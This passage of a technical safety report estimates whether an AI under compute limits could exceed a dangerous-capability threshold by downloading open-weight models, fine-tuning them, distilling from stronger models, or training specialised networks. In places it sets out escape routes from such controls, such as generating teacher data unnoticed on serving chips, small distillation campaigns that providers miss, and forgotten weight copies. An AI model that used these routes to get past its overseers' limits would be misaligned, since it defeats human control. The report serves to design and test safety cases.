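| Ability | Who measured it | When | Lag of open models |
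|---|---|---|---|
| General | Epoch AI | October 2025 | 3 months |
| General | Epoch AI | January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| Cybersecurity | AISI | Most of 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| Cybersecurity | AISI | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Cybersecurity | Epoch AI | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

The general lag of four months corresponds to 8 points on the Epoch AI index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

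Epoch AI has a version of the index built from cybersecurity tests. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that GLM-5.3, from Z.ai, leads the open models with a score of 160. This is between GPT-5.4 (157, released in March) and GPT-5.5 (162, released in April). The best closed models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, score 171. Some of these scores are based on only a few tests.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares open-weight and closed models on 70 short cyber tasks and on longer simulated attacks. The open-weight model GLM-5.2 matches closed models released four months before it on the short tasks, but on "The Last Ones", one of the simulated attacks, it only gets as far as a closed model released nearly seven months before it. AISI treats the second result as weaker evidence because it has few simulated attacks. It also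 didn't try to get the best performance out of the open models, so the true lag is probably a little shorter.

*How far behind are open models?* gives some evidence of a longer lag, estimating 8 to 10 months on private benchmarks and 4 to 6 months on public ones, perhaps because developers tune their models to public benchmarks. However, private testers often use outside hosting companies, whose faults can make an open model look worse than it is. An assessor should use the shorter estimates because they are more cautious.

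The lag also limits how long a bound stays valid. If a closed model can do something dangerous in cybersecurity today, an open model will probably be able to do it in about half a year, and the AI could then use that model without training anything.

### What further training adds

Researchers first measured the value of a pretrained starting point in units of data. Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, trained models to predict Python code, some from scratch and some after pretraining on ordinary text. They then worked out how much extra Python a model trained from scratch would have needed to match the pretrained one. They called this the effective data transferred, $D_T$, and found that when Python was scarce it followed

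$$D_T=k\,D_F^{\,\alpha}\,N^{\,\beta},$$

where $D_F$ is the amount of fine-tuning data in characters and $N$ is the number of parameters. For transfer from text to Python, $k=1.9\times10^4$, $\alpha=0.18$ and $\beta=0.38$. In one example, a model with 40 million parameters had 300,000 characters of Python to learn from, and pretraining was worth about 1,000 times as much again.

Because $\alpha$ is small, this advantage shrinks as the trainer gets more data. With ten times as much fine-tuning data, $D_T$ grows only 1.5-fold, so the factor by which pretraining multiplies the data falls 6.6-fold. When Python data was plentiful, pretraining even made the smallest models worse, an effect the researchers called ossification. The formula for $U(C)$ therefore keeps $S(C)$, since a trainer with a small model and a great deal of specialised data might do better from scratch.

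A later law puts the amount of pretraining into the formula directly. In *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024), the loss after $p$ tokens of pretraining and $f$ examples of fine-tuning is

$$L(p,f)=(G+A\,p^{-\alpha})\,f^{-\beta}+E.$$

As $p$ grows, the term with $A$ approaches zero and the loss approaches $G f^{-\beta}+E$. $G$ therefore measures how much the model still depends on specialised data, however long its pretraining was. The leading open models have seen tens of trillions of tokens, so they may well be close to this limit. If so, an AI that downloads one is limited mainly by its access to good examples of the dangerous skill, and much less by a cap on FLOP. $G$ is probably small for hacking, because the pretraining data contain so much code, and larger for practical laboratory work.

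Both laws predict loss, which is only loosely linked to ability, as earlier sections showed. Hernandez and colleagues also studied only one pair of data types, and they did not study reinforcement learning, which is now the main way to improve a model at tasks with checkable answers.

### Cheap gains from post-training

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) measured ability directly in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. They collected published results on ways to improve a finished model and expressed each improvement as a compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which training compute would have to increase to produce the same improvement. Most gains were above 5 and many were above 20. Fine-tuning typically used less than 1% of the original training compute.

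| Enhancement | Compute-equivalent gain | Fine-tuning cost, as a share of training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Learning to use tools such as a calculator and a search engine | Over 20 on facts, mathematics and dates | 0.1% |
| Learning to use a web browser | Over 13 on question answering | 0.01% |
| A second model that picks the best of 100 answers | Over 26 on a mathematics test | 0.05% |
| Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned scientific text | About 5 on science, over 67 on mathematics | 10% |
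| Training on human examples and preferences | Over 3,900 on following instructions, none on many other tests | 0.3% |

The company's $10^{22}$ FLOP is about 0.1% of V4 Pro's pretraining compute, which is enough for any of the first three. At face value, a 20-fold gain on V4 Pro would equal training with $1.9\times10^{26}$ FLOP, which is in the range used for the largest closed models.

That calculation almost certainly overstates what is possible today. Davidson and colleagues studied models that had received little post-training. Developers now build most of these enhancements into a model before releasing it, so an attacker can't get the same gains again. The gains are also specific to particular skills, and the researchers had little confidence in any single figure because they relied on other people's experiments. They recommend that developers keep a "safety buffer" by taking protective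 measures before a model reaches the level of ability they consider hazardous.

Reasoning models have since added the roughly tenfold gain mentioned in the previous section. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimates this gain by comparing GPT-4o with o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model.

A base model can improve a lot with a little reinforcement learning. Magic pretrained its largest recent model with $1.63\times10^{24}$ FLOP, then trained it on mathematics using reinforcement learning, without fine-tuning on examples or a teacher model. The model passed 90% on AIME 2026, a difficult American mathematics competition, with one attempt per problem, after reinforcement learning that used $3.3\times10^{21}$ FLOP, about 0.2% of its pretraining compute. That is about 2,300 H100-hours, or $7,000 at the central rate, which is well within the company's budget.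 The real cost would probably be somewhat higher, because chips tend to run less efficiently while a model generates its own attempts.

AIME makes the result look stronger than it is, because its problems are fairly easy for current models. On Magic's own harder test, the same model scored 72%, while GPT-6 Astra solved every problem. Magic's smaller model had a tenth of the pretraining and scored 31% on that test, which suggests that the starting point also matters a great deal.

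The methods also work on the largest open models. In a 12-hour run, LMSYS (2026), a group that develops open-source software for running language models, raised Kimi K3's score on AIME 2024 from 43.3% to 76.7%. Much of this gain was probably ability the model already had. Kimi K3 as released solved 75% of Magic's harder problems, so its low starting score suggests that LMSYS ran it under restrictive settings, such as a short limit on its answers.

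### Extrapolating reinforcement learning

An assessor would like to predict $\Delta_m(C)$ from a few small runs. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), the share of problems a model solves follows an S-shaped curve in the logarithm of compute:

$$R(C)=R_0+\frac{A-R_0}{1+(C_{\text{mid}}/C)^{B}}.$$

$R_0$ is the score before reinforcement learning, and $A$ is the ceiling that the score approaches during the run. $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute at which the run has achieved half of the gain from $R_0$ to $A$, and $B$ sets how steeply the score rises.

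A reliable estimate of $A$ would give an upper bound on what reinforcement learning could add on any budget. But *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) points out that the curve usually flattens only late in training, later than most runs with limited compute reach. Before that, a straight line in the logarithm of compute, which has no ceiling, also fits well. Predictions from either law were highly reliable in mathematics for up to twice the compute used in the fit, but they varied more in coding and planning.

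So an assessor who wants to know what $10^{22}$ FLOP of reinforcement learning could add should do a real run with at least half that compute, which costs about $10,000. For a cyber skill, which is closer to coding and planning, using the full amount would be better. Even then, the fitted $A$ applies to one choice of training tasks and settings, and the AI might choose better ones.

### A worst-case test of gpt-oss

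OpenAI tried to measure $a_m+\Delta_m$ directly before it released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the model to be as capable as possible in biology and, separately, in cybersecurity. They assumed an attacker with technical skill and a seven-figure dollar budget for GPU time. At the central rate, $1 million buys about a tenth of the compute used to train gpt-oss-120b.

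The fine-tuned model improved clearly in biology, partly because it stopped refusing to answer. It scored below o3, a closed OpenAI model released that April, on all but one of OpenAI's own biology tests, and roughly matched o3 on average in tests by the non-profit SecureBio. It barely improved in cybersecurity, where its gain on professional-level capture-the-flag exercises was within the margin of error and it stayed below o3. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety advisers concluded the model did not reach its "High" level of risk in either field.

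The cyber result suggests that $\Delta_m$ can be small even with a large budget. Most of the model's failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly and giving up on promising approaches too soon, and training on cyber exercises did little to fix them. This is consistent with Magic's result because Magic started from a base model, whereas gpt-oss-120b had already been through extensive reinforcement learning. Most of the easy gains were therefore already included in $a_m$. An assessor who adds Magic's gain to the score of a finished model will count the same improvement twice.

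The study also gives a rough idea of whether an AI could train an open model up to the closed frontier. On the Epoch AI index, o3 scores about 6 points above gpt-oss-120b, slightly less than the recent 8-point gap between open and closed models. OpenAI's fine-tuning brought gpt-oss-120b roughly level with o3 on SecureBio's biology tests, but not in cybersecurity. This evidence comes from one model by one developer, and the index scores are uncertain by several points.

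OpenAI may also have fallen short of the worst case. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training sets were fairly small and their tools simple. They estimate that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional exercise to solve 75% of them. Needing that many attempts would seriously hinder an attacker who has to stay hidden on a live network, but would be much less of a problem for an AI that can practise on its own copy of the target software.

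### Gaps left by filtered data

How much an AI gains by starting from an open-weight model depends on what the developer left in the training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues removed text related to biological threats, then pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens. Fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of such text did not close the gap in the models' knowledge. Earlier safeguards, which were added after pretraining, had failed after much less fine-tuning.

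Training on these 300 million tokens took only about $1.3\times10^{19}$ FLOP, close to the smallest budget considered earlier, 10 GPU-hours. The company's AI could use nearly 800 times as much compute, so the result is weak evidence about what it could restore. The filtered models could still use dangerous information when it was in their prompt. This matters for an AI with internet access, which might be able to look up what its model lacks and add it to the prompt.

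In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) expressed the effect of filtering training data as lost compute. They removed medical text, as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject, and trained models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. The loss of efficiency grew with scale. For the largest model, removing whole documents made training about 30 times less compute-efficient on medical text, and removing individual tokens made it more than 7,000 times less efficient.

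If a developer had filtered V4 Pro that thoroughly, and the effect were no larger at its scale, its pretraining would be worth about $1.4\times10^{21}$ FLOP on the filtered subject, less than the company's own budget. The model would keep its general abilities, which would help it learn the missing subject from new data, so restoring the knowledge wouldn't necessarily take 7,000 times the usual compute.

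Light filtering of training data seems to achieve little. For gpt-oss, OpenAI roughly halved several sets of biology data, yet the model did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability that was trained on the full amount. Even thorough filtering helps bound what an AI could train only if every capable open model lacks the same knowledge, because the AI can choose which one to download. Filtering also seems less promising for hacking, because it is hard to remove the dangerous knowledge without removing much of what a model needs for ordinary programming.

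### When a bound survives

For an AI with internet access, the bound holds only if the threshold is above what the best open-weight model could reach after the AI spends its budget improving it. In July 2026, this might have been true if the threshold was completing all 32 steps of "The Last Ones". In AISI's tests, GLM-5.2 with 100 million tokens kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11 on average, then stalled. Fine-tuning could have improved GLM-5.2 a good deal without getting it through the remaining 21 steps, and fine-tuning had added little to gpt-oss's cybersecurity performance.

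That margin may already be gone. By October, GLM-5.3 scored just below GPT-5.5, one of two closed models that had shown some of the largest jumps in cyber ability AISI had seen. GLM-5.3 also produced working exploits for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each, from security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. An assessor would have to repeat the July test with GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, and again after each major model release.

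A bound meant to last a year has to allow for models that don't exist yet. With a lag of six to seven months, open models will probably pass today's closed frontier in cybersecurity well before the year is over. The threshold would therefore have to be far above what current closed models can do, including the assessed AI. A bound meant to last a month can use existing open models, plus a margin for one or two releases.

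The alternative is to keep weights away from the AI, as the company in the example tries to do. Blocking downloads isn't enough, because a forgotten copy on a shared disk also belongs in $W$. A 1.4-terabyte copy of Kimi K3 is hard to overlook, but a 4-bit copy of gpt-oss-120b takes up only about 60 gigabytes. If the company can show that $W$ is empty, the ceiling falls back to $S(C)$ and the scaling laws for training from scratch apply again. As with compute quotas, the safety case must then include evidence that the access controls would hold against the assessed AI.

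## Learning from a stronger model

An AI that can't get useful weights may still be able to train its own model on a stronger model's answers. This distillation can break the third premise of a training bound, just as downloading weights can. The gain depends on the teacher and on the model the student starts from.

### How distillation works

The trainer collects prompts, such as mathematics problems or passages of ordinary text. For each prompt, the teacher supplies an answer, an answer with the reasoning that led to it (a reasoning trace), or its probabilities for every possible next token. The trainer may discard bad responses, and then adjusts the student's weights until the student's predictions resemble the teacher's.

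If the teacher supplies only text, this is ordinary training with the teacher's words in place of human ones. If it supplies probabilities, the student minimises

$$-\sum_a p(a)\log q(a)$$

at each position, where $p(a)$ is the teacher's probability for token $a$ and $q(a)$ is the student's. A line of text shows the student one acceptable continuation, while the probabilities show how plausible all the others were, so the student learns more from each token. In a variant called on-policy distillation, the student writes its own attempts and the teacher scores every token of them. This corrects the mistakes that the student actually makes, but the trainer needs the teacher's probabilities for text that the student wrote.

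The cost in FLOP is roughly

$$C\approx 6N_SD_S+2N_TD_S+6N_TD_T,$$

where $N_S$ and $N_T$ are the parameters of the student and teacher, $D_S$ is the number of tokens the student trains on, and $D_T$ is the number the teacher trained on. The terms are the costs of training the student, running the teacher and training the teacher. A trainer who uses an existing teacher never pays the last of these, which is usually by far the largest. If the teacher's outputs are already in a public dataset, the trainer doesn't pay to run the teacher either.

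### A scaling law for distillation

The most careful study of these trade-offs is by Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*. They trained students and teachers with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on web text, using the teacher's full probabilities, and fitted a formula for the student's loss to 697 runs:

$$L_S=L_T+\frac{1}{L_T^{c_0}}\left(1+\Big(\frac{L_T}{d_1\tilde L_S}\Big)^{1/f_1}\right)^{-c_1f_1}\left(\frac{A'}{N_S^{\alpha'}}+\frac{B'}{D_S^{\beta'}}\right)^{\gamma'}$$

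$L_T$ is the teacher's loss, and the teacher's size and training data matter only through it. $\tilde L_S$ is the loss the student would have reached by ordinary training on the same number of tokens. The last bracket shrinks as the student gets bigger or trains for longer, much as in the Chinchilla law. The bracket before it depends on how far ahead of the student the teacher is. The fitted constants are $c_0=2.549$, $c_1=522.6$, $d_1=1.315$, $f_1=0.090$, $A'=2243$, $B'=24181$, $\alpha'=0.321$, $\beta'=0.637$ and $\gamma'=0.764$.

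Training a student with 1 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens takes $1.2\times10^{20}$ FLOP. Under the paper's law for ordinary training, its loss would be 2.37. A teacher with a loss of 2.0 lowers that to 2.28. An ordinary run at 20 tokens per parameter would need about $3\times10^{20}$ FLOP to reach 2.28, so the teacher reduces the training compute needed for that loss by a factor of about 2.5.

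That advantage disappears if running the teacher counts against the trainer's compute budget. A compute-optimal teacher with a loss of 2.0 has nearly 8 billion parameters, and running it over 20 billion tokens takes another $3.1\times10^{20}$ FLOP, so distillation takes more compute than training without a teacher. A smaller teacher trained for longer would take less compute to run.

Busbridge and colleagues find that distillation beats ordinary training at equal compute if the teacher already exists or has other uses that justify training it, and if the student's budget is below a threshold that rises with the student's size. Above that threshold, ordinary training does as well, because both methods approach the best loss that a model of that size can reach. If the teacher would have to be trained for a single student, ordinary training is always better. In one comparison, distillation needed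 about three quarters of the usual compute for a student with 500 million parameters and half for one with 10 billion. The paper labels these figures as including the teacher's pretraining, but that contradicts its main result, so they probably include only the compute used to run the teacher.

A better teacher also starts to hurt the student at some point. For the 1-billion-parameter student above, the formula gives the lowest student loss, 2.25, when the teacher's loss is about 1.7. When the teacher's loss is 1.5, the student's loss rises to 2.29. The paper calls this the capacity gap and attributes it to the student's difficulty in modelling a teacher that is too good. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) adds that the best teacher changes when the student gets more training.

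An assessor can't count on the capacity gap to hold a student back, since the trainer can pick a weaker teacher. But the gap does limit how much any teacher can add in this setting. Even the ideal teacher in the example contributes a factor of only 3.3, far less than the factor of 50 from better recipes.

However, the law is of limited use here because it predicts loss on web text for students trained from scratch on the teacher's full probabilities. The researchers did not test training on sampled answers, which is how most people distil a commercial model, usually starting from a pretrained student.

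### From copied style to copied reasoning

Early results from training on a stronger model's sampled answers were discouraging. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) trained open models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's output. Human raters judged about 70% of the trained models' answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better. But on tests of knowledge, coding and problem solving, training closed little or none of the gap between the base models and ChatGPT, except on tasks that the training examples covered heavily. The models had learned ChatGPT's confident, well-organised style without its accuracy. They improved a lot when the base model was better, but barely improved with more examples.

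*DeepSeek-R1* (January 2025) described a reasoning model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek and a set of students trained on that model's outputs. DeepSeek collected about 800,000 examples, roughly 600,000 of them reasoning traces that had ended in a correct answer, and fine-tuned open-weight models on them without reinforcement learning. Later that month, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) showed in *s1* that far fewer examples could be enough. They chose 1,000 hard questions, collected reasoning traces for them from a Google model, and used these to train a 32-billion-parameter student in 26 minutes on 16 H100s. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) then compared on-policy distillation with reinforcement learning on the same student.

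| Student | What it learned from | Training | Score on AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1, 32 billion parameters | 1,000 traces | 7 H100-hours | 57%, up from 27% |
| DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter student | 800,000 examples | about 50 H100-hours | 29% |
| DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter student | 800,000 examples | about 1,100 H100-hours | 73% (teacher: 80%) |
| Qwen3, 8 billion parameters | Scores from a larger Qwen3 model | 1,800 GPU-hours | 74%, up from 55% |

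The hours for DeepSeek's students are estimates that assume 5,000 tokens per example and two passes over the data. In the running example, all four runs fit easily within the company's 7,000 GPU-hours.

Distillation also took much less compute than having the student discover the same skill through reinforcement learning. With the Qwen3 student, reinforcement learning used ten times as many GPU-hours and reached only 68%. DeepSeek's large-scale reinforcement learning on the 32-billion-parameter base model reached 47%, compared with 73% from distillation.

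Several things had changed since 2023. Students now trained on reasoning traces, which show each step of the work, whereas a short answer mostly shows how an answer should look. The new datasets concentrated on problems with checkable answers, and the students had much better pretraining. Pretraining probably matters most for s1, because 1,000 examples can hardly teach a model mathematics. Muennighoff and colleagues also trained on all 59,000 of their candidate examples, which took 394 H100-hours and gave about the same scores. The traces seem mainly to have brought out ability the student already had, which fits the earlier finding about base models.

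A weaker student may gain much less. *Capability Scaling-Down Laws for LLM Compression* (2026) found that, in distillation on small budgets, question answering improved while loss on mathematics and code barely changed. The gains reversed when the same data was heavily reused.

### A stronger model behind an API

Many developers sell access to their models through an API, an interface that lets other programs send prompts and receive answers. A student model trained on those answers usually performs somewhat worse than its teacher, as DeepSeek's students did. It can do better if the trainer uses several teachers, or an automatic checker that removes wrong answers so the student learns only from correct ones. For a narrow skill with checkable answers, an assessor should therefore assume that a capable open-weight student can at least match the strongest model the AI can query.

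Refusals by the teacher offer only partial protection. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) reports, from the company's own research on distilled models, that distillation can help a model gain dangerous biological or cyber capabilities even if the exchanges contain little on those subjects, because general reasoning carries over. This goes well beyond what Gudibande and colleagues saw in 2023. Anthropic gives no figures for the effect and has a commercial interest in stopping distillation, but the claim is plausible given how much reasoning traces have improved student models in mathematics.

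The same report gives the volume of exchanges that Anthropic attributes to unauthorised distillation of its models by Chinese companies.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million |
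| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 |

These numbers have grown quickly. In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reported 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 accounts, which it attributed to DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax. According to Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, Anthropic's June figure for Alibaba was 28.8 million exchanges over about six weeks, partly overlapping with those in the table. Google and OpenAI also said in February that Chinese companies were harvesting their models' outputs. A joint advisory from the American security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) says these campaigns have taken billions of tokens from American models since late 2024.

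Not every exchange became a training example, and none of these figures measures how much the student models gained. But the figures do suggest that today's open-weight models already got some of their ability from closed ones. An assessor who tests the open-weight models directly has therefore counted that contribution, and catch-up rates for training efficiency also include it.

The volumes are also a poor guide to how many exchanges an assessed AI would need. Even Xiaomi's 400,000 exchanges are 400 times the size of the s1 dataset, which has 1,000 examples. A provider that can detect a campaign of millions of exchanges might easily miss a campaign of a thousand exchanges.

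### What a teacher dataset costs

Suppose an AI uses reasoning traces of 5,000 tokens each to train a 32-billion-parameter model it already has. One attempt in four passes its checker, so it must generate four times as many tokens as it keeps. The teacher uses 100 billion parameters for each token, and the student trains on the data twice. As before, the API costs $5 per million tokens.

| | 1,000 examples | 800,000 examples |
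|---|---|---|
| Tokens kept | 5 million | 4 billion |
| Tokens generated | 20 million | 16 billion |
| Price through an API | $100 | $80,000 |
| Compute to generate them (FLOP) | $4\times10^{18}$ | $3.2\times10^{21}$ |
| Compute to train the student (FLOP) | $1.9\times10^{18}$ | $1.5\times10^{21}$ |
| Total as a share of $10^{22}$ FLOP | 0.06% | 47% |

If the teacher was pretrained on 30 trillion tokens, its pretraining alone took $1.8\times10^{25}$ FLOP, nearly 4,000 times as much as the whole project in the right-hand column.

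Generating the large dataset costs more than training on it, so a limit on spending or teacher tokens restricts its use more than a limit on training jobs does. No realistic budget would restrict use of the small dataset, but the AI would still need a good set of problems and a pretrained student.

The table counts the teacher's compute against the AI's budget, and an assessor has to make sure it is actually counted. If the assessed AI is the teacher and writes the examples during its normal work, on chips the company provides for serving it, the $3.2\times10^{21}$ FLOP won't appear in any count of training jobs.

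### The assessed AI as the teacher

An AI with no outside access can still act as a teacher for a model it trains. The AI has failed the dangerous-capability test, so a student that only copied it would fail too. The bound is therefore at risk only if a student can surpass its teacher.

Students sometimes do. *Scaling Properties of Same-Family On-Policy Distillation* covers 25 pairings of Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. The researchers trained the teachers on mathematics with reinforcement learning and then distilled them into students that had not had this training. Whenever the student was larger than its teacher, its best score was higher than the teacher's. For teachers no larger than the student, the fitted law is

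$$1-G=0.97\,N_S^{-0.30}\,N_T^{\,0.27}\,(1-G_T)^{0.95},$$

where $G$ is the student's best score, $G_T$ is the teacher's score, and the sizes are in billions of parameters. The student's error is nearly proportional to the teacher's, and it falls as the student gets larger. With the smallest teacher, the 14-billion-parameter student reached 77.7%. The law implies that this teacher scored only about 40% itself.

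The larger model presumably already had much of the ability behind that 77.7% and needed only a little guidance to show it. This makes the result a concern mainly when the AI can get a student with better pretraining than its own. The company's AI can't, because it has no stored weights to start from, and $10^{22}$ FLOP is enough for far less pretraining than the AI itself received. The study also found that a teacher much larger than the student could be less effective than a smaller one. The smallest student reached 40.8% with a 3-billion-parameter teacher but 37.7% with a 14-billion-parameter one. Passing the skill up through a chain of ever larger students gave worse results than teaching the last one directly.

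A checker gives the AI another way past its own level. If it solves a problem with probability $p$ on each independent attempt, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

If each attempt succeeds with probability $p=2\%$, the chance of at least one success in $k=100$ attempts is 87%. The AI can save the successes and train a student on them, and the student may then solve such problems reliably on the first try. Repeating the process on harder problems is a simple form of reinforcement learning, and it also needs $p$ to be above zero.

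A generous running budget in the definition of $X$ covers some of this, because it lets the AI make many attempts during the test. It covers less for long tasks where every step must succeed. If an attack has 32 steps, as "The Last Ones" does, and each succeeds independently 90% of the time without retries, the whole attack succeeds 3% of the time. Raising the rate per step to 98% raises the total to 52%. Training on checked successes is a natural way to get this improvement in hacking, where successes are easy to check. It is poorly suited to laboratory work, where checking an answer may require a real experiment and take weeks.

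A reasonable allowance has two parts. First, the company would multiply the effective compute of training from scratch by about 3, the most that a teacher added in the worked example of the distillation law. This is probably generous for general ability, because an AI that can't read its own weights can supply only text. Second, the company would assume that a student could match the assessed AI on any narrow, checkable skill and somewhat exceed it. It therefore matters how close the AI came to passing the test. If it solved most of the steps some of the time, a student could plausibly pass.

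### An ensemble of equals

A trainer can also improve on a model without a stronger teacher, by training several similar models and averaging their predictions. Kim, Kotha and colleagues tested this in *Pre-training Under Infinite Compute*, using only 200 million tokens of web text. Their best single model with 300 million parameters had a loss of 3.57, and an ensemble of eight such models had a loss of 3.32. They then trained a new 300-million-parameter student on a mix of the real text and text generated by the ensemble. Its loss was 3.36, so it kept 83% of the ensemble's gain at an eighth of the size.

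The student didn't beat the ensemble, but it was much better than a model of its size trained only on the real text. A student could also surpass a single teacher of its own size. When the researchers used one 300-million-parameter model to generate the extra text, the new student reached a loss of about 3.43, roughly what their best method for single models would approach with unlimited parameters. This improvement didn't require a checker. Training on a model's own output can degrade later models, but mixing in the real text seems to have prevented that.

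These methods use more compute so that they need less data. With 16 passes over the text, as for the best single model, training eight models takes about $4.6\times10^{19}$ FLOP. A trainer with plenty of text could instead use that compute to train a 620-million-parameter model on 12 billion tokens, about 60 times as much text as Kim and colleagues limited themselves to. An ensemble is therefore a poor way to improve general ability on a limited compute budget, and an assessor needn't add anything to the estimate for it.

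It is more useful where examples are scarce, as they may be for a dangerous skill that developers have filtered out of public data. Kim and colleagues estimate that combining larger models with larger ensembles could match standard training with 5.17 times less data. Their best actual ensemble, five models with 1.4 billion parameters each, needed 3.75 times less. If a bound relies on the AI having too few examples of some skill, the assessor should assume that each example is worth about five in ordinary training.

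## Checking for specialised models that need little compute

The estimates so far describe general language models, which learn about everything in their training text. A model built for one task can need far less compute, because it doesn't have to learn anything else and its designer can fit the architecture to the task. It also has its own curve relating compute to ability, which can differ greatly from the Chinchilla law or the general capability boundaries. An assessed AI with a small budget might therefore be able to train a specialised model that reaches a dangerous level in a single skill, even if no language model trained with that budget comes close.

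General models' relative performance varies widely from task to task, and specialised training can open much larger gaps. *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) had leading models from early 2026 play each other at several games. Gemini 3 Pro Preview finished about 1,100 rating points above Claude Opus 4.5 at chess but finished behind it at poker.

### A task with a known curve

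The clearest example is the board game Hex, in which two players take turns placing pieces and each tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) trained about 200 neural networks to play Hex on boards from 3×3 to 9×9. The networks learned by self-play using AlphaZero, a method in which the network proposes moves, a search explores what could follow and selects a move, and the network learns from the selected moves and the results of the games. Jones saved 2,800 snapshots during training, played them against one another, and took the best result at each amount of compute.

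Jones measured ability in Elo, a rating scale on which a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. Perfect play is fixed at zero, so weaker players have negative ratings. For a board of width $b$ and training compute $C$, the fitted curve is

$$E(C,b)=\min\Big\{0,\ \max\big[\,570-270\,b,\ \ 510\log_{10}C-430\,b-4400\,\big]\Big\}.$$

The term $570-270b$ is the rating of random play, where every network starts. Once a network begins to improve, each tenfold increase in compute adds about 510 points until the network reaches perfect play. A player with twice its opponent's compute wins roughly two thirds of the games. Increasing the board width by one multiplies the compute needed for perfect play by $10^{430/510}\approx7$.

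A curve like this makes a training bound easy to calculate. Training a perfect player takes about $1.6\times10^{16}$ FLOP on a 9×9 board, which is about 1% of what an H100 does in an hour, and $3.9\times10^{19}$ FLOP on a 13×13 board. The smallest budget considered earlier, 10 GPU-hours or $1.4\times10^{19}$ FLOP, is too small for the 13×13 board by a factor of 2.8. The best player trained within that budget would be about 220 Elo points below perfect play and score about 22% against a perfect opponent.

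The bound also depends on how much compute is available to run the model. In Jones's tests, the search covered 64 positions per move. On the 9×9 board, ten times as much training could replace about 15 times as much search, and vice versa. If this trade-off holds on larger boards, searching about 210 positions per move would make up for the 2.8-fold shortfall in training compute, and the bound on the 13×13 board would fail.

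Jones also found that curves fitted only to smaller boards predicted the results on larger ones well, and that the error fell exponentially with the number of boards in the fit. All the training took about 500 GPU-hours on consumer chips. These results are encouraging for an assessor, who would often like to study easy versions of a dangerous task and extrapolate to the hard one. But the 13×13 example still goes four board sizes beyond the data, and Jones notes that the smoothness might be peculiar to Hex and its simple rules. Neumann and Gros's *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) reports that Elo also rises with the logarithm of compute in Connect Four and Pentago, which is some evidence that the smoothness isn't peculiar to Hex.

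A task's own curve also needs the correction for better recipes. The chess model in *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and Chalmers, 2024) outplayed AlphaZero with an eighth of the computation, mainly because its network had a better way to represent the positions of pieces. The curve also doesn't cover ordinary programs. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) points out that Stockfish, the strongest chess engine, uses a neural network to judge positions but still relies largely on a classical search algorithm. An AI that writes such a program needs no training compute for the part of the skill that is in the code, so tests of the assessed AI itself have to cover what it could do by writing such programs.

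### Tiny networks on reasoning puzzles

Nobody has fitted a comparable curve for ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles on grids of coloured cells. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of input and output grids, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. François Chollet designed the benchmark to test reasoning about unfamiliar problems, so a specialised model might seem unlikely to do well on it.

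Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025) nevertheless got good results in *Less is More* with the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), which has 7 million parameters in two layers. TRM starts with a guess at the output grid. It then runs the same two layers repeatedly to update a hidden working state and uses that state to revise the guess. It does this for up to 16 rounds. Reusing the layers gives a tiny network as many steps of computation as a very deep one.

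TRM solved 44.6% of the puzzles in ARC-AGI-1 and 7.8% of those in the harder ARC-AGI-2. DeepSeek R1, a general reasoning model with nearly 100,000 times as many parameters, solved 15.8% and 1.3%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 37.0% and 4.9%. Training TRM took about three days on four H100s, or 288 GPU-hours. This would cost $850 at the central price and use at most about $4\times10^{20}$ FLOP if the chips ran at 40% utilisation.

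The same compute would train a compute-optimal language model with 1.8 billion parameters on 37 billion tokens, which could not compete with Gemini 2.5 Pro. DeepSeek R1 probably used somewhat less compute than its successor DeepSeek-V3.2, which used $4.2\times10^{24}$ FLOP. So TRM used roughly a ten-thousandth of R1's compute and scored nearly three times as high on ARC-AGI-1. The 50-fold correction for better recipes is far too small to account for this difference.

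Small networks have improved since, largely through changes to the recipe.

| Model | Parameters | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRM (2025) | 7 million | 44.6% | 7.8% |
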